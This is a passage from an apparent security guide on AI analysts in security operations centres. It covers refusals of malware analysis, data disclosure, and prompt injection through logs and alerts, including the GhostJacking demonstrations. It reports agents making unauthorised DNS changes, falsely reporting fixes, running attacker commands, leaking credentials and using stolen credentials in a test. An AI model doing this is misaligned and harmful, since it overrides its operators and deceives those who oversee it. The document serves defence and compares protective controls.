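Zscaler advises teams to escalate every refusal. Whether people can handle the extra work depends on how many there are. Suppose, for example, an AI analyst reads 5,000 files a day and a person needs 20 minutes for each file it refuses. If it refuses 1% of them, the team has 50 files to review, which is about 17 hours of work a day, enough for two full-time human analysts. At the 34.3% rate from the student competition, the team would have 1,715 files a day and need about 70 analysts.

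Escalation works better if files go next to a sandbox or another automatic tool, as Cohen suggests, and a person reads only the files those tools can't settle. If the other tools settled nine in ten of those 1,715 files, seven analysts could handle the rest. That is still a lot of people, so a team with such a high refusal rate also needs to change the model or its access.

ESET warns that attackers may cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review. An attacker could exploit the rule in this way by putting the same forbidden text in thousands of harmless files to fill the queue and hide one important file among them. Grouping files with the same text would reduce the damage, since an analyst could then deal with most of them together.

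The file also has to be kept somewhere safe in the meantime. For open-source packages, Zscaler recommends a cooldown period during which nobody in the company can install a newly released version. This gives people time to examine packages the AI refused to analyse, and outside researchers time to report malicious ones. A cooldown is less suitable for an urgent security update or a file already running on a laptop.

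#### Marking the file as data

Cohen also recommends marking the file as data, which gives some protection against hidden instructions. It may do much less against refusals because, as Cohen notes, the filter evaluates the entire input at once. Weapons text may therefore trigger the filter even inside a marked block. The test did not compare marked and unmarked files, so teams should test marking on their own product before relying on it.

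#### Detection without a language model

Tools that don't use a language model are the most dependable backup, because forbidden text can't make them refuse. Cohen lists warning signs in the Shai-Hulud package that simple rules could catch. The package was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything, yet it ran a program during installation. It also unpacked and executed a large block of scrambled code. Socket notes that pattern matching, tests for scrambled data and behaviour monitoring still work on the Hades files.

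These tools have gaps of their own, and the people behind Hades were trying to exploit them at the same time. In some packages, they moved the code that starts the malware out of the readable Python source and into compiled files, which reviewers often examine less closely. In another, they shipped that code without the malicious file itself, so a rule that requires both would miss it. These tools are also weakest as a backup on the files for which a team most needs the model, such as those in Project Ire's harder test, which Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify.

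#### Verified access

A provider can relax its filters for customers whose identity it has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels, and the lowest, Defense Access, covers malware analysis and incident response. Individuals and organisations on paid plans can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Organisations must also confirm that they use security measures such as multi-factor authentication.

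Checking the account addresses the authorisation problem that the competition study found. Anyone can claim in a prompt to be on the defending team, so the claim is weak evidence. An account check gives the provider information that an attacker can't supply just by writing it into a request or a file.

Anthropic warns that users approved for verified access may still see some blocks on permitted work. More importantly, the programme changes only the cybersecurity filters, and those for other subjects, such as biology, stay on at every level. Hades and GuardBreaker contain text about nuclear or biological weapons, so a filter may well stop a verified malware analyst who examines their files. The programme is therefore a good remedy for refusals over ordinary malware analysis, but probably a poor one for the refusals that attackers have tried hardest to cause.

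Its conditions also rule out some teams. It covers certain Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not Fable. Most members must let Anthropic retain their data. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own security work, so a firm that analyses malware for clients needs separate permission.

#### A local model

A team can avoid the provider's filter by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. In Cohen's test, the local copy of Qwen analysed the file that Claude's filter blocked. A local model also keeps the sample inside the organisation.

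Running a model locally removes the outside filter, but the model may still refuse requests because of its training. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6% of the students' requests. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the leading commercial ones. A model that never refuses may still be easy to mislead, as Qwen3-8B was in the tests by Crawford and colleagues.

A local model is therefore more useful as a supplement to the stronger commercial model than as a replacement. A team can keep the commercial model for most files and send only the refused ones to the local model. It should investigate any file the local model flags, but it should not release a file on the local model's "benign" verdict alone, because the attacker may have planted the forbidden text to get the file past the stronger model.

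## Attacks through logs and alerts

An attacker who hides text in malware must get the file into somebody's analysis queue before an AI analyst can read the text. Logs are much easier to reach, because a web request or a failed login is enough to put text in them.

Blocking an attack doesn't keep the attacker's text out of the logs. When a web firewall stops a malicious request, it saves a copy because investigators need to know exactly what the attacker tried. An accurate log can therefore contain false statements written by the attacker. Blocking a request can even help its text reach a model, because analysts ask AI tools to review the short list of blocked requests, not the millions of harmless-looking ones that nobody reads.

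### One failed login, from attacker to analyst

A researcher at SpiderLabs, then part of the security company Trustwave and now part of LevelBlue, demonstrated the problem in 2025. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes tests with a web request and a failed login to a Linux-style server. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* adds a failed Windows login, which went through these steps:

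1. The attacker tries to log in with a username and domain name that contain instructions for an AI reader. The login fails.
2. Windows logs the failure. It records the time and the true source address, and copies the username and domain as the attacker typed them.
3. The monitoring software puts the log entry into a model's prompt as plain text. Only the field names now separate what Windows observed from what the attacker wrote.
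4. The model writes a summary. It replaces the true source address and computer name with those of a payroll computer, and doesn't mention the instructions.
5. The analyst reads that the payroll computer tried to log in as an administrator, along with advice to check its address for malicious activity.

The meaning changes at step 4, but step 3 makes this possible. The log stays correct throughout, so the attack relies on the analyst not opening the original entry, which would show the true address and a very odd username.

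The false summary sends the SOC to investigate a harmless machine while the attacker works elsewhere. In the other two tests, the text made the model replace the attacker's address with a false one, which would hide where the attack came from. Limits on field length don't offer much protection either. Windows usernames have a documented limit of 20 characters, but Windows logged much longer ones in full.

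These tests show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. LevelBlue doesn't name the models or say how many attempts failed, and each model received a single log entry and a short prompt with no defences. LevelBlue reported the long usernames to Microsoft, which decided they didn't need an immediate fix. That decision is defensible because a stricter limit on usernames in Windows wouldn't stop attacks through web logs, where the text can be far longer.

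A commercial product had a similar weakness. In December 2024 the security company Tenable told Google that text in a log entry could control the summaries written by Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for managing cloud systems. An attacker could use this to put a phishing link in a summary from a tool the reader trusts. Google changed the log summaries to show full web addresses as text instead of clickable links. This makes a disguised link easier to spot, but does not stop a log entry from changing the summary's description of an attack.

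### Labels, summaries and advice

In May 2026 Pandey and Bhujang measured how often such attacks work on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They generated 200 artificial log entries for each test, and 120 of these recorded attacks such as password guessing and attempts to run database commands. They added text aimed at the model to each of these 120 entries, in one field that an outsider could fill. The model then had to label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

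They tried four kinds of text:

- Direct orders told the model to abandon its instructions.
- Persona attacks posed as a note from security staff who vouched for the entry.
- False structure imitated the end of the log and then a conclusion, so the conclusion seemed to come from the software.
- Disguised orders looked like encoded data.

The researchers tested each kind of text against no defence and three simple defences. The first put every field inside tags, with a note to the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that removed suspicious keywords. The third used the tags and restricted the model's output to a few labels or pre-written sentences. Four kinds of text, four levels of defence and three tasks made 48 combinations.

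Direct orders never got the model to label an attack benign, and disguised orders failed at every task. Persona attacks were the most effective at changing labels, making the model call 68% of the malicious entries benign when there was no defence. False structure was the most effective against summaries. It succeeded 96% of the time, but only 38% when the model had to use a fixed output format.

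Averaged over all the attacks and tasks, success fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with a fixed format. But half of the attacks in this average barely work, and a sensible attacker wouldn't use those. The success rate of the best attack in each case is more informative:

| Task | No defence | Tags | Tags and keyword filter | Tags and fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling an entry | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
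| Summarising an entry | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommending a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Extra defences did not always help. Persona attacks on labels succeeded 15% of the time with tags alone and 33% with tags and a fixed format, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Pandey and Bhujang note that the fixed format takes effect only after the model has read the false claim. This explains why the format didn't help, but not why the attacks succeeded more often. They didn't test the keyword filter and the fixed format together, which might have worked better than either alone.

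#### Why summaries fared worst

An attacker can influence more choices when a model summarises an entry than when it labels one. A label is one choice from a short list, but to write a summary the model must also choose which facts to include and how strongly to word them. False structure is well suited to attacking summaries because it gives the model what looks like a finished conclusion to repeat.

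Part of the gap comes from the scoring. An attack on a label counted as successful only if the model answered "benign", whereas an attack on a summary also counted if the model left out the attack or accepted the planted instruction. The researchers counted no explicit benign labels in the undefended summaries with false structure, although a sample summary they print says the entry "has been classified as benign". Either way, software that searches summaries for the word "benign" would be a poor safeguard.

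False structure corrupted 96% of undefended summaries but changed only 17% of undefended labels to "benign". This suggests that the model could usually detect the attack but left it out of its summary. A SOC could request the label separately and have a person review any entry where the label and summary disagree. Nobody has tested this here, and an attacker could combine false structure with a persona attack to target both the summary and the label.

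#### What one small, older model can show

GPT-4o-mini's results show that these defences are incomplete, since a fixed format still let through 38% of attacks in a simple test. A SOC can't use the results to estimate how often its current model would fail. The artificial entries came from templates for six kinds of attack, and the attackers' text was fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could practise.

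Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst, using published results on older models to set its failure rates. The simulation predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended labeller, but the real figure was zero. Using GPT-4o-mini's figures to predict a newer model's behaviour could lead to an equally large error.

Even the zero for direct orders applies only to one very familiar kind of order, which developers train models to reject. LevelBlue's instructions were just as direct, but they asked for a small change to a summary, and at least three models complied.

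### GhostJacking

The attacks in those tests produced only misleading answers. The model could only produce text, so someone had to believe an answer before it could cause harm. In an unauthorised action, the model uses a tool to do something its operator never asked for, and the damage may be complete before anyone reads its output.

Tenet, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, demonstrated this second kind of harm at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas on 9 August 2026, using a technique it called GhostJacking. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* gives the fullest account of the demonstrations, which involved three widely used services.

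Cloudflare filters traffic on its way to websites. Tenet sent a malicious request, which Cloudflare's firewall blocked and logged. When a user asked an AI agent to review the blocked requests, the agent treated text in the log entry as a finding it had to fix. Without authorisation, it edited the company's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find a domain, so that web and email traffic went to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then misleadingly reported the issue as resolved.

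This attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a setup that Cloudflare recommends. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Even 55% would be alarming for an attack that takes one web request. The result also shows that models much newer than GPT-4o-mini can fail badly.

The other two services, Datadog and Sentry, let outsiders invent a whole event, rather than just some of the text in a real one. Datadog monitors software and Sentry collects error reports. Both issue keys that companies put in their websites' public code so that visitors' browsers can report problems. An attacker can copy a key and send a false report. In the Datadog demonstration, an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, and the agent ran a command from a fake urgent alert and gave away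 cloud passwords.

The Sentry demonstration used two agents. Sentry's own assistant, Seer, read a fake error report and adopted the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then followed Seer's advice and ran the attacker's code. The Russian news report *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the coding agent didn't need to see the fake report.

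#### How close this is to real attacks

PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* says all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests and nobody has confirmed a real-world attack. It also warns against applying the Cloudflare success rate to other models or setups.

An earlier version of the Sentry attack was tested outside the laboratory. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that AI agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code in June 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across popular coding agents, which ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. A real attack of this type therefore seems quite feasible, although coding agents on developers' machines differ from a SOC's tools.

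The estimates of how many companies are exposed are much weaker. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by stating that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This seems to be based on the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%), but a company can use either service without connecting an AI agent that has permission to make changes. Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup. Antipov notes that Tenet extrapolated its larger estimate, more than 15,000 organisations, from 73 public documents about 48 companies.

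#### The vendors' replies

Tenet told all three companies in June. Its researchers said that the companies had fixed what they could before the talk, and that the platforms acknowledge they can't close the underlying gap at their end. Forkast reports that, according to Tenet, Sentry responded to the June attack by calling the problem "technically not defensible" and adding a filter for one particular string. The filter stops Tenet's own test and little else. Anthropic fixed a separate flaw that Tenet had found, which let data escape from the Claude Desktop app.

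The vendors are partly right, because a firewall that rewrote hostile requests before logging them would deprive investigators of evidence. But a company that offers both a log reader and a tool for changing DNS records could do more about the agents by warning customers not to give both tools to the same one.

### How permissions set the damage

As with hostile files, the damage depends on what the manipulated tool is allowed to do. The same malicious log entry could make a summariser write a false summary, a triage agent close the alert about the attack, and an agent that manages DNS give the attacker control of the company's domain.

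In Tenet's demonstrations, the agents only took actions that their users had permission to take, so access controls and other security products had no violation to detect. It can also be hard to work out afterwards what happened, because if an agent changes DNS settings through an engineer's account, the records show that the engineer made the change. Jeff Brown, an adviser at the research firm IANS, calls this "attribution collapse" in the firm's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026).

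A tool with no permissions can still cause an action if another program acts on its output without checking it. For example, if other software reads the false summary from the Windows test and isolates the computer it names, one failed login disconnects the payroll department.

### Four controls compared

Some controls limit what a misled agent can do, while others make a false summary less likely or easier to catch:

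| Control | What it prevents | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changes to settings, accounts or firewall rules | People or other software must make every fix | False summaries, and leaks if the agent can contact outside addresses |
| Separate identities for reading and acting | Raw log text reaching an agent that can make changes | More accounts to manage and slower responses | The reader can pass on the attacker's advice |
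| Fixed output formats | Planted links and other free text | Less detail, and unusual incidents may not fit | The wrong choice from the list |
| Links from each summary sentence to its raw record | False statements that nobody can trace | Storage, and analysts' time to check | Events that the summary leaves out |

#### Read-only access

Read-only access gives the most protection for the least effort, but a team has to check everything the agent can do, not just its connection to the logs. In one version of the Cloudflare demonstration, the agent read the logs through a read-only connection and changed DNS records through a different one. With Datadog, the damage came from the agent's ability to run commands on the engineer's machine, so making the Datadog connection read-only would not have prevented it. IANS therefore recommends keeping agents that read logs away from login systems, DNS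 and live services.

Tenet also recommends blocking outgoing connections by default. An agent that can't change anything may still be able to send data out, since even a request for a web page can contain a password. The agent then can't look up an unfamiliar address or file on the open internet, so the team has to approve each outside source it needs.

#### Separate identities for reading and acting

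With separate identities, one agent reads the logs but cannot act, while another can act but never reads raw logs. Each has its own account, so investigators can tell each agent's actions from the other's and from those of employees.

In the Sentry demonstration, Seer and the coding agent were already separate, but the attack still worked because the attacker's advice passed from one to the other in free text and gained credibility on the way. The separation is much stronger if the first agent can pass on only a few fixed items, such as an alert number and an action from an approved list, and ordinary software checks them, as in the tool authorisation that Santos-Grueiro tested. The attacker could still cause the first agent to choose the wrong action, but couldn't send the second agent a command.

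Cloudflare (2026) describes a related design for its managed security service. Ordinary software collects the evidence, AI agents analyse it, and human analysts receive the recommendations. If a model doesn't control which evidence is collected, injected instructions can't make it skip collecting a log, but it can still misread the evidence it receives.

#### Fixed output formats

A fixed format still depends on the model choosing correctly within it, as the 38% success rate against summaries shows. It works better to have software copy the time, source address and computer name straight from the log fields and let the model write only the explanation. This would have kept the correct address on the analyst's screen in all of LevelBlue's tests, whatever the model wrote beside it.

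Teams can also use a log's known structure to clean the text before the model reads it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which misleading records steered agents that run IT systems into compromising those systems. A filter that took account of the records' structure blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance. It did better than Pandey and Bhujang's keyword filter, but may not work as well in a SOC. An agent that repairs a slow server can often do without the exact text a visitor sent, but a security analyst may need that text to recognise the attack.

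#### Links to the raw record

A link to the log entry lets an analyst check a claim in seconds. In the Windows test, an analyst who clicked on the sentence about the payroll computer would have seen an entry with a different computer's name. The links have to come from software that tracks which record is which, because a misled model could attach a real link to a false sentence. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends saving storage by keeping identifiers and pointers in an agent's records instead of full copies of the logs.

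Many analysts won't click through to the raw record, particularly when the summary is reassuring. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts missed far more malicious emails when the agent had called them safe. A SOC can reduce this problem by having software open the raw record whenever the model advises closing a serious alert.

Omissions are harder to catch because the summary has no link to an alert it leaves out. Software can compare the alerts given to the model with those cited in its summary. If the model received 40 alerts and the summary cites 37, the analyst should see the other three first.

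## What is disclosed when malware is sent to an external model

A language model reads a program's code as text and doesn't run it, so sending malware to an AI company for a model to read shouldn't infect the company. However, an agent with a shell, a command line from which it can start programs, may run the sample to see what it does. OpenAI, for example, offers hosted containers, temporary isolated machines where a model can run commands.

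A tool that runs unknown code has to be kept away from anything valuable. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had left some of its tests of Claude's hacking skills connected to the internet. In one test, Claude put a package on the Python registry PyPI, and 15 outside systems retrieved it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says one of these systems belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The package stole working credentials that it could reach from the scanner, and Claude used them to get into more of the company's systems.

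A model that only reads a sample avoids this danger, but it still has to receive the sample's contents. If the model is external, meaning that another organisation runs it, those contents leave the SOC's control.

### How a submission can cause harm

Samples often contain information about their victims. A program built to attack one company may include the company's name, its internal server addresses or a stolen password. An infected document may be a real contract that an attacker has altered. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, notes that uploaded samples reveal far more about particular companies than they used to, because attackers now rely heavily on tailored email fraud.

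A submission can also break a contract or the law even if nobody misuses the file. A firm that investigates break-ins for clients may have promised not to share their data. Zeltser's *How to Share Malware Samples With Other Researchers* tells analysts to confirm, before sharing a sample, that their obligations to employers and clients allow it.

A team that submits malware for analysis can also lose its account, because the files look like the misuse that online services try to stop. Zeltser describes how the file host Mediafire suspended public access to the samples of Contagio, a malware research blog, after Google's Safe Browsing service reported harmful files there. AI providers also flag accounts. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, from July 2026, some users with flagged accounts may have to supply a passport or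 driving licence and a selfie when they appeal. Anthropic says this affects few users and gives them an alternative to outright suspension. A SOC that sends every suspicious file through one account still needs another way to analyse files if it loses that account.

The attacker may find out that somebody has discovered the malware. He can then delete evidence, switch to other tools or steal what he came for before the defenders are ready to remove him. How easily he finds out depends mostly on where the sample goes.

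### Private requests and shared repositories

A request to a commercial model goes to the provider, and sometimes to a cloud company that hosts the model, but other customers can't search for it. A standard upload to VirusTotal, by contrast, adds the file to a shared collection. The security companies whose products scan the file receive it, and other businesses that pay for VirusTotal's premium services can get it too, as ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* explains. VirusTotal's *Informativa sulla privacy per VT4Browsers + Google TI*, the privacy notice for its browser extension, also lists verified security professionals and companies as recipients.

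Attackers don't need any of that access to watch for their own malware, because they know the file's hash and can look it up on VirusTotal's public site. If they built the file for a single victim, a match means that victim has probably found it. WaterISAC notes that attackers have used scanning services for years to check whether antivirus products detect their samples. Attackers can't search the private requests that a model provider receives in the same way.

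A private request can still alert the attacker. If an agent opens a web address from the sample, or a sandbox lets the sample contact the attacker's server, the visit appears in that server's logs. Running the sample offline prevents this, but the analysis will then reveal much less about malware that downloads its main component from the server.

#### Documents that companies uploaded by mistake

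In 2019 the Israeli security company Otorio found thousands of unprotected files on VirusTotal from pharmaceutical, industrial, car and food companies. Some were factory blueprints, and Otorio's chief executive said the files showed how to break into a production floor. Claims Journal reports that Otorio found no sign that attackers had used any of the documents. The companies seem to have exposed harmless files by uploading them to check whether they were safe.

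VirusTotal replied that it screens customers, cuts off those who abuse the data and removes files uploaded by mistake. It had also warned users in its terms of service at the time, preserved in *Historic Terms of Service* (2021), under which they agreed to upload only samples they wished to share publicly. Under the same terms, VirusTotal passed each sample to its partners immediately and received an irrevocable licence to use it. Otorio complained that some security teams uploaded files without understanding these terms.

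Automation makes the mistake easier to repeat. In March 2022 the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, warned that organisations were uploading suspicious or quarantined email attachments automatically or semi-automatically. According to ThreatDown, these included some of the BSI's own restricted warnings. An AI agent with permission to upload files could upload thousands of such attachments before anyone noticed. A SOC can prevent this by letting the agent look up hashes but not upload files.

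#### Private scanning

VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes a paid service for files that a customer can't share. The files stay on VirusTotal's own systems, which usually delete them after 24 hours, and nobody outside the customer's organisation can see the report. The customer can choose whether the sandbox has internet access. The report includes static analysis, sandbox results and comparisons with similar files in the shared collection, but not the antivirus verdicts, which are the main reason many people use VirusTotal.

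VirusTotal asks customers to upload a file to the standard service if a private scan clearly shows it is malicious, so that other defenders can learn to detect it. This is good advice for malware sent to thousands of people, because the file contains little information about any one victim and its author expects somebody to find it. For a targeted sample, it is safer to wait until the attacker no longer has access, and then share a version without the victim's details.

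In fairly old guidance, WaterISAC encourages its members to send samples from sensitive investigations to WaterISAC itself, to MS-ISAC (a similar body for state and local governments) or to a federal cybersecurity centre for confidential handling. These organisations can compare a sample with other victims' cases without putting it where the attacker can find it.

### What AI providers keep

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep business customers' data for limited periods, with exceptions. The main terms for their APIs are as follows:

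| Service | How long the provider normally keeps prompts and answers | Exceptions that matter for malware analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Longer if Anthropic needs them to enforce its usage policy |
| Anthropic API with zero data retention | Only until it returns the answer | Anthropic can keep content to combat misuse, and always keeps its safety classifiers' results |
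| Anthropic's Mythos-class models, including Fable | 30 days, even for most customers with zero data retention | Approved staff can read flagged content, which Anthropic may keep for longer |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in logs used to detect abuse | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Only until it finishes the request | Some features still store data, and OpenAI can exclude particular models |

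The Anthropic terms come from the company's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, *API and data retention* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

The exceptions to the normal retention period may matter more to malware analysts than the period itself, though they hardly matter to most customers. An automated filter is much more likely to flag a prompt full of password-stealing code than an ordinary business document, even when the provider's policy permits the work.

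Consumer accounts are a worse choice for submitting a malware sample. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. Users can turn off the setting that allows training on their chats, but this doesn't remove data from existing models or from training runs in progress. OpenAI doesn't train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in.

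#### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention reduces how much a thief could steal from the provider later, but the provider's computers still process the sample. If a contract forbids a SOC from sending a client's files to third parties, the provider's promise to delete them quickly may not make the submission legal.

Whether the promise applies also depends on how the SOC sends the file. With OpenAI, the promise covers text in an ordinary request, but a sample uploaded to the company's file storage stays there until the customer deletes it. Data sent to any outside tool the model connects to is subject to that tool operator's rules. An encrypted cache of the model's calculations on a prompt can remain on the machine for up to 24 hours.

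The law may also restrict where data can go. OpenAI can store and process API data in the United States or Europe. In Australia, Canada, Japan and several other places, it offers local storage but not local processing, so it may process the data elsewhere.

#### Two ways of looking for misuse

The two companies disagree about whether they need to hold customers' data to detect misuse of their best models. Anthropic, which introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026, argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when somebody sends hundreds of variations of a prompt hoping one gets past the safeguards. By default its staff can't read the data, and when an approved reviewer opens flagged content, the system records this in a log that the reviewer can't change. Anthropic has since told some customers with zero data retention that they can use Fable without the rule.

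Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with a system OpenAI announced in August. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls, where software looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of any alert.

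OpenAI's design keeps a sample more confidential but does less to protect the account. OpenAI can still act on an alert, and to prove that the work was legitimate, the customer may have to show OpenAI the files they wanted to keep private. Anthropic's verified access involves a similar trade-off, since most members must accept data retention to get fewer refusals.

### The CISA uploads and the Anthropic intrusion

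Business terms don't protect data that someone submits through a different account. In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. He was then acting director of CISA, the American agency that defends federal civilian networks. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that the documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". The uploads set off automated security alerts and led to a review at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

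Pandagle (2026) reports in *CISA Acting Director’s ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims* that the department later confirmed Gottumukkala had temporary permission to use ChatGPT. But permission to use a tool doesn't determine which documents may be uploaded to it. In a letter of 5 February 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley asked what limits applied, which documents Gottumukkala had uploaded and whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove them, and he requested answers within two weeks (Grassley, 2026).

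None of these accounts describes an outsider obtaining the documents, so the harm is unclear. But the case shows the limits of an alert that arrives after an upload. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, says OpenAI promises in its privacy policy to process deletion requests within 30 days, with exceptions. Deletion doesn't remove content that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account for training. A SOC that wants to keep samples out of consumer chatbots therefore has to block uploads and give analysts an approved tool good enough that they will use it instead.

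Providers are also targets. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited other companies' business software, as part of a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's security. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic account records.

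Anthropic says that Cathedral didn't access its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. Cathedral's draft report describes material consistent with this, including meeting transcripts, salaries and internal messages. Anthropic also says that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and didn't disclose everything it had done, but Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

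The intrusion is weak evidence about the safety of samples stored at Anthropic, because Cathedral's agents got into different systems. Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Customer records could still help an attacker who wants to write text that misleads a SOC's AI analyst, by revealing which company's model to practise on.

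### Choosing what to send

A SOC often doesn't have to send the whole file. Suppose an engineering firm, Harlow Pumps, finds an unknown program on one of its servers. The attacker built it for this firm alone, and it contains the firm's name, the address of an internal file server and the stolen password of a backup account. The SOC wants to know what the program does without telling outsiders about the break-in.

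| What the SOC sends | What it reveals | What analysis it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The file's hash | That somebody is interested in this exact file | A check for known files, which will probably find nothing |
| Imports, section sizes and a list of capabilities | Roughly what the program can do | A preliminary verdict |
| Decompiled code with names and secrets replaced | How the program works, and anything the SOC forgot to replace | An explanation of most of its behaviour |
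| The whole file | Everything, including the firm's name and the password | Full static analysis, and a sandbox run if the service offers one |

#### Hashes and selected features

Searching for the file's hash is the right first step, and *Is VirusTotal Safe for Private Files?*, from the antivirus vendor Gridinsoft, also recommends doing this before any upload. A search doesn't send the file, but it isn't completely private, because VirusTotal's business customers can see lookup activity for files in its collection. A hash alone is useless to a language model because it contains no information about what the program does.

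The model can work from selected features, but the SOC has to check what they include. A digest that quotes strings from the file, like those of Basciano and colleagues, might well include Harlow's password, because software that picks out suspicious strings would probably select it.

#### Redacted code

Redacted code is probably the best choice for Harlow. The SOC can prepare it in four steps:

1. Decompile the program and decrypt its strings on the firm's own computers.
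2. Search the result for the firm's name, internal addresses, staff usernames and anything that looks like a password.
3. Replace each one with a label, such as "internal server 1" or "password 1", and keep the list of real values inside the firm.
4. Send the model only the functions that need explaining.

Each password or server name should get the same label everywhere it appears, so that the model can still work out that the program uses password 1 to log in to internal server 1 and copies its files. An analyst restores the real values afterwards. The label shouldn't be a hash of the password, because anyone who obtained the hash could hash millions of common passwords and look for a match.

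Decryption has to come before the search because a search can't find text that the malware has scrambled. If Harlow sent the code without decrypting it, a capable model might recover the password during its analysis and include it in the answer.

Redaction can also remove clues. Spence and colleagues found that AI agents rely heavily on names. Replacing a value with a label that describes it should do less damage than leaving a blank, but they didn't test this. The SOC can limit the loss by replacing only details that identify the victim or give access to something.

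#### The whole file

Sometimes the model needs the whole file, for instance when the program is packed and the firm's own tools can't unpack it. The attacker already has the password in the file, so the added risk is that somebody else gets it too. The firm can remove that risk by changing the password. Gridinsoft advises companies to treat an upload of sensitive data as an exposure and replace any secrets in the file.

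Changing the password may alert the attacker that the firm has found him, so Harlow might prefer to wait until it cuts off his access, and to send only redacted code until then. Harlow can't replace its name as it would a password, so outsiders who learn that someone built malware to attack Harlow Pumps will always know about the break-in.

If Harlow does send the whole file, and its contracts allow it, a private request to a model provider with zero data retention is much safer than a standard VirusTotal upload. The greatest danger in this example is that the attacker finds out too early, and he can check for the file only if it is uploaded to VirusTotal. Most malware doesn't need this much care. A fake delivery notice sent to a million people, for example, contains nothing about the firm that received it, so the SOC can send the whole thing.

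### Local models

A model that runs on the organisation's own computers can read the whole file without any of these disclosures. No provider can keep the sample, show it to a reviewer or suspend the account. A SOC that handles classified files or clients' secrets may be allowed to use only a local model.

Running a model locally gives weaker analysis, because the best models that a SOC can download trail the leading commercial ones, and a small team may only have the hardware for a much smaller model. The difference may not matter on easy files, as Cohen's test with a local copy of Qwen suggests, but it can be large on files protected against analysis. In Spence and colleagues' test, that protection reduced an older model's performance much more than a newer one's.

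Malware can still mislead a model that is kept in-house, as Crawford and colleagues showed with two open-weight models. Local models are at a disadvantage because an attacker who knows which one a SOC uses can download an identical copy and practise on it as often as he likes, with access to the model's internal scores. With a commercial model, he usually can't see those scores, and the provider may notice and close his account.

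A local model keeps data inside the organisation only if the software around it doesn't send that data out. An agent that looks up web addresses, sends files to an online scanner or runs samples in a sandbox with internet access can disclose as much as sending the sample to an external model would. The SOC has to restrict those connections separately. It also has to protect the prompts and reports that the system saves, since they may contain the same passwords and names as the sample.

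Many SOCs could use both a local and an external model. The local model analyses the original file first, and the SOC sends the external model redacted versions of the functions that the local one can't explain. The local model can also look for names and secrets that the ordinary redaction software missed. Text in the sample might cause it to classify a real password as harmless, so the SOC should let it add redactions but never remove the software's.

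## When a verdict should trigger a block

Reaching a verdict on an item and deciding to block it are separate steps, and blocking can do harm. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) make this distinction in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*. A detector raises an alarm or doesn't, and then somebody decides whether to respond. The least harmful decision is sometimes to ignore an alarm and sometimes to respond without one. A security operations centre (SOC) that wants to automate this decision needs to know how likely a verdict is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

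### How many alarms are correct

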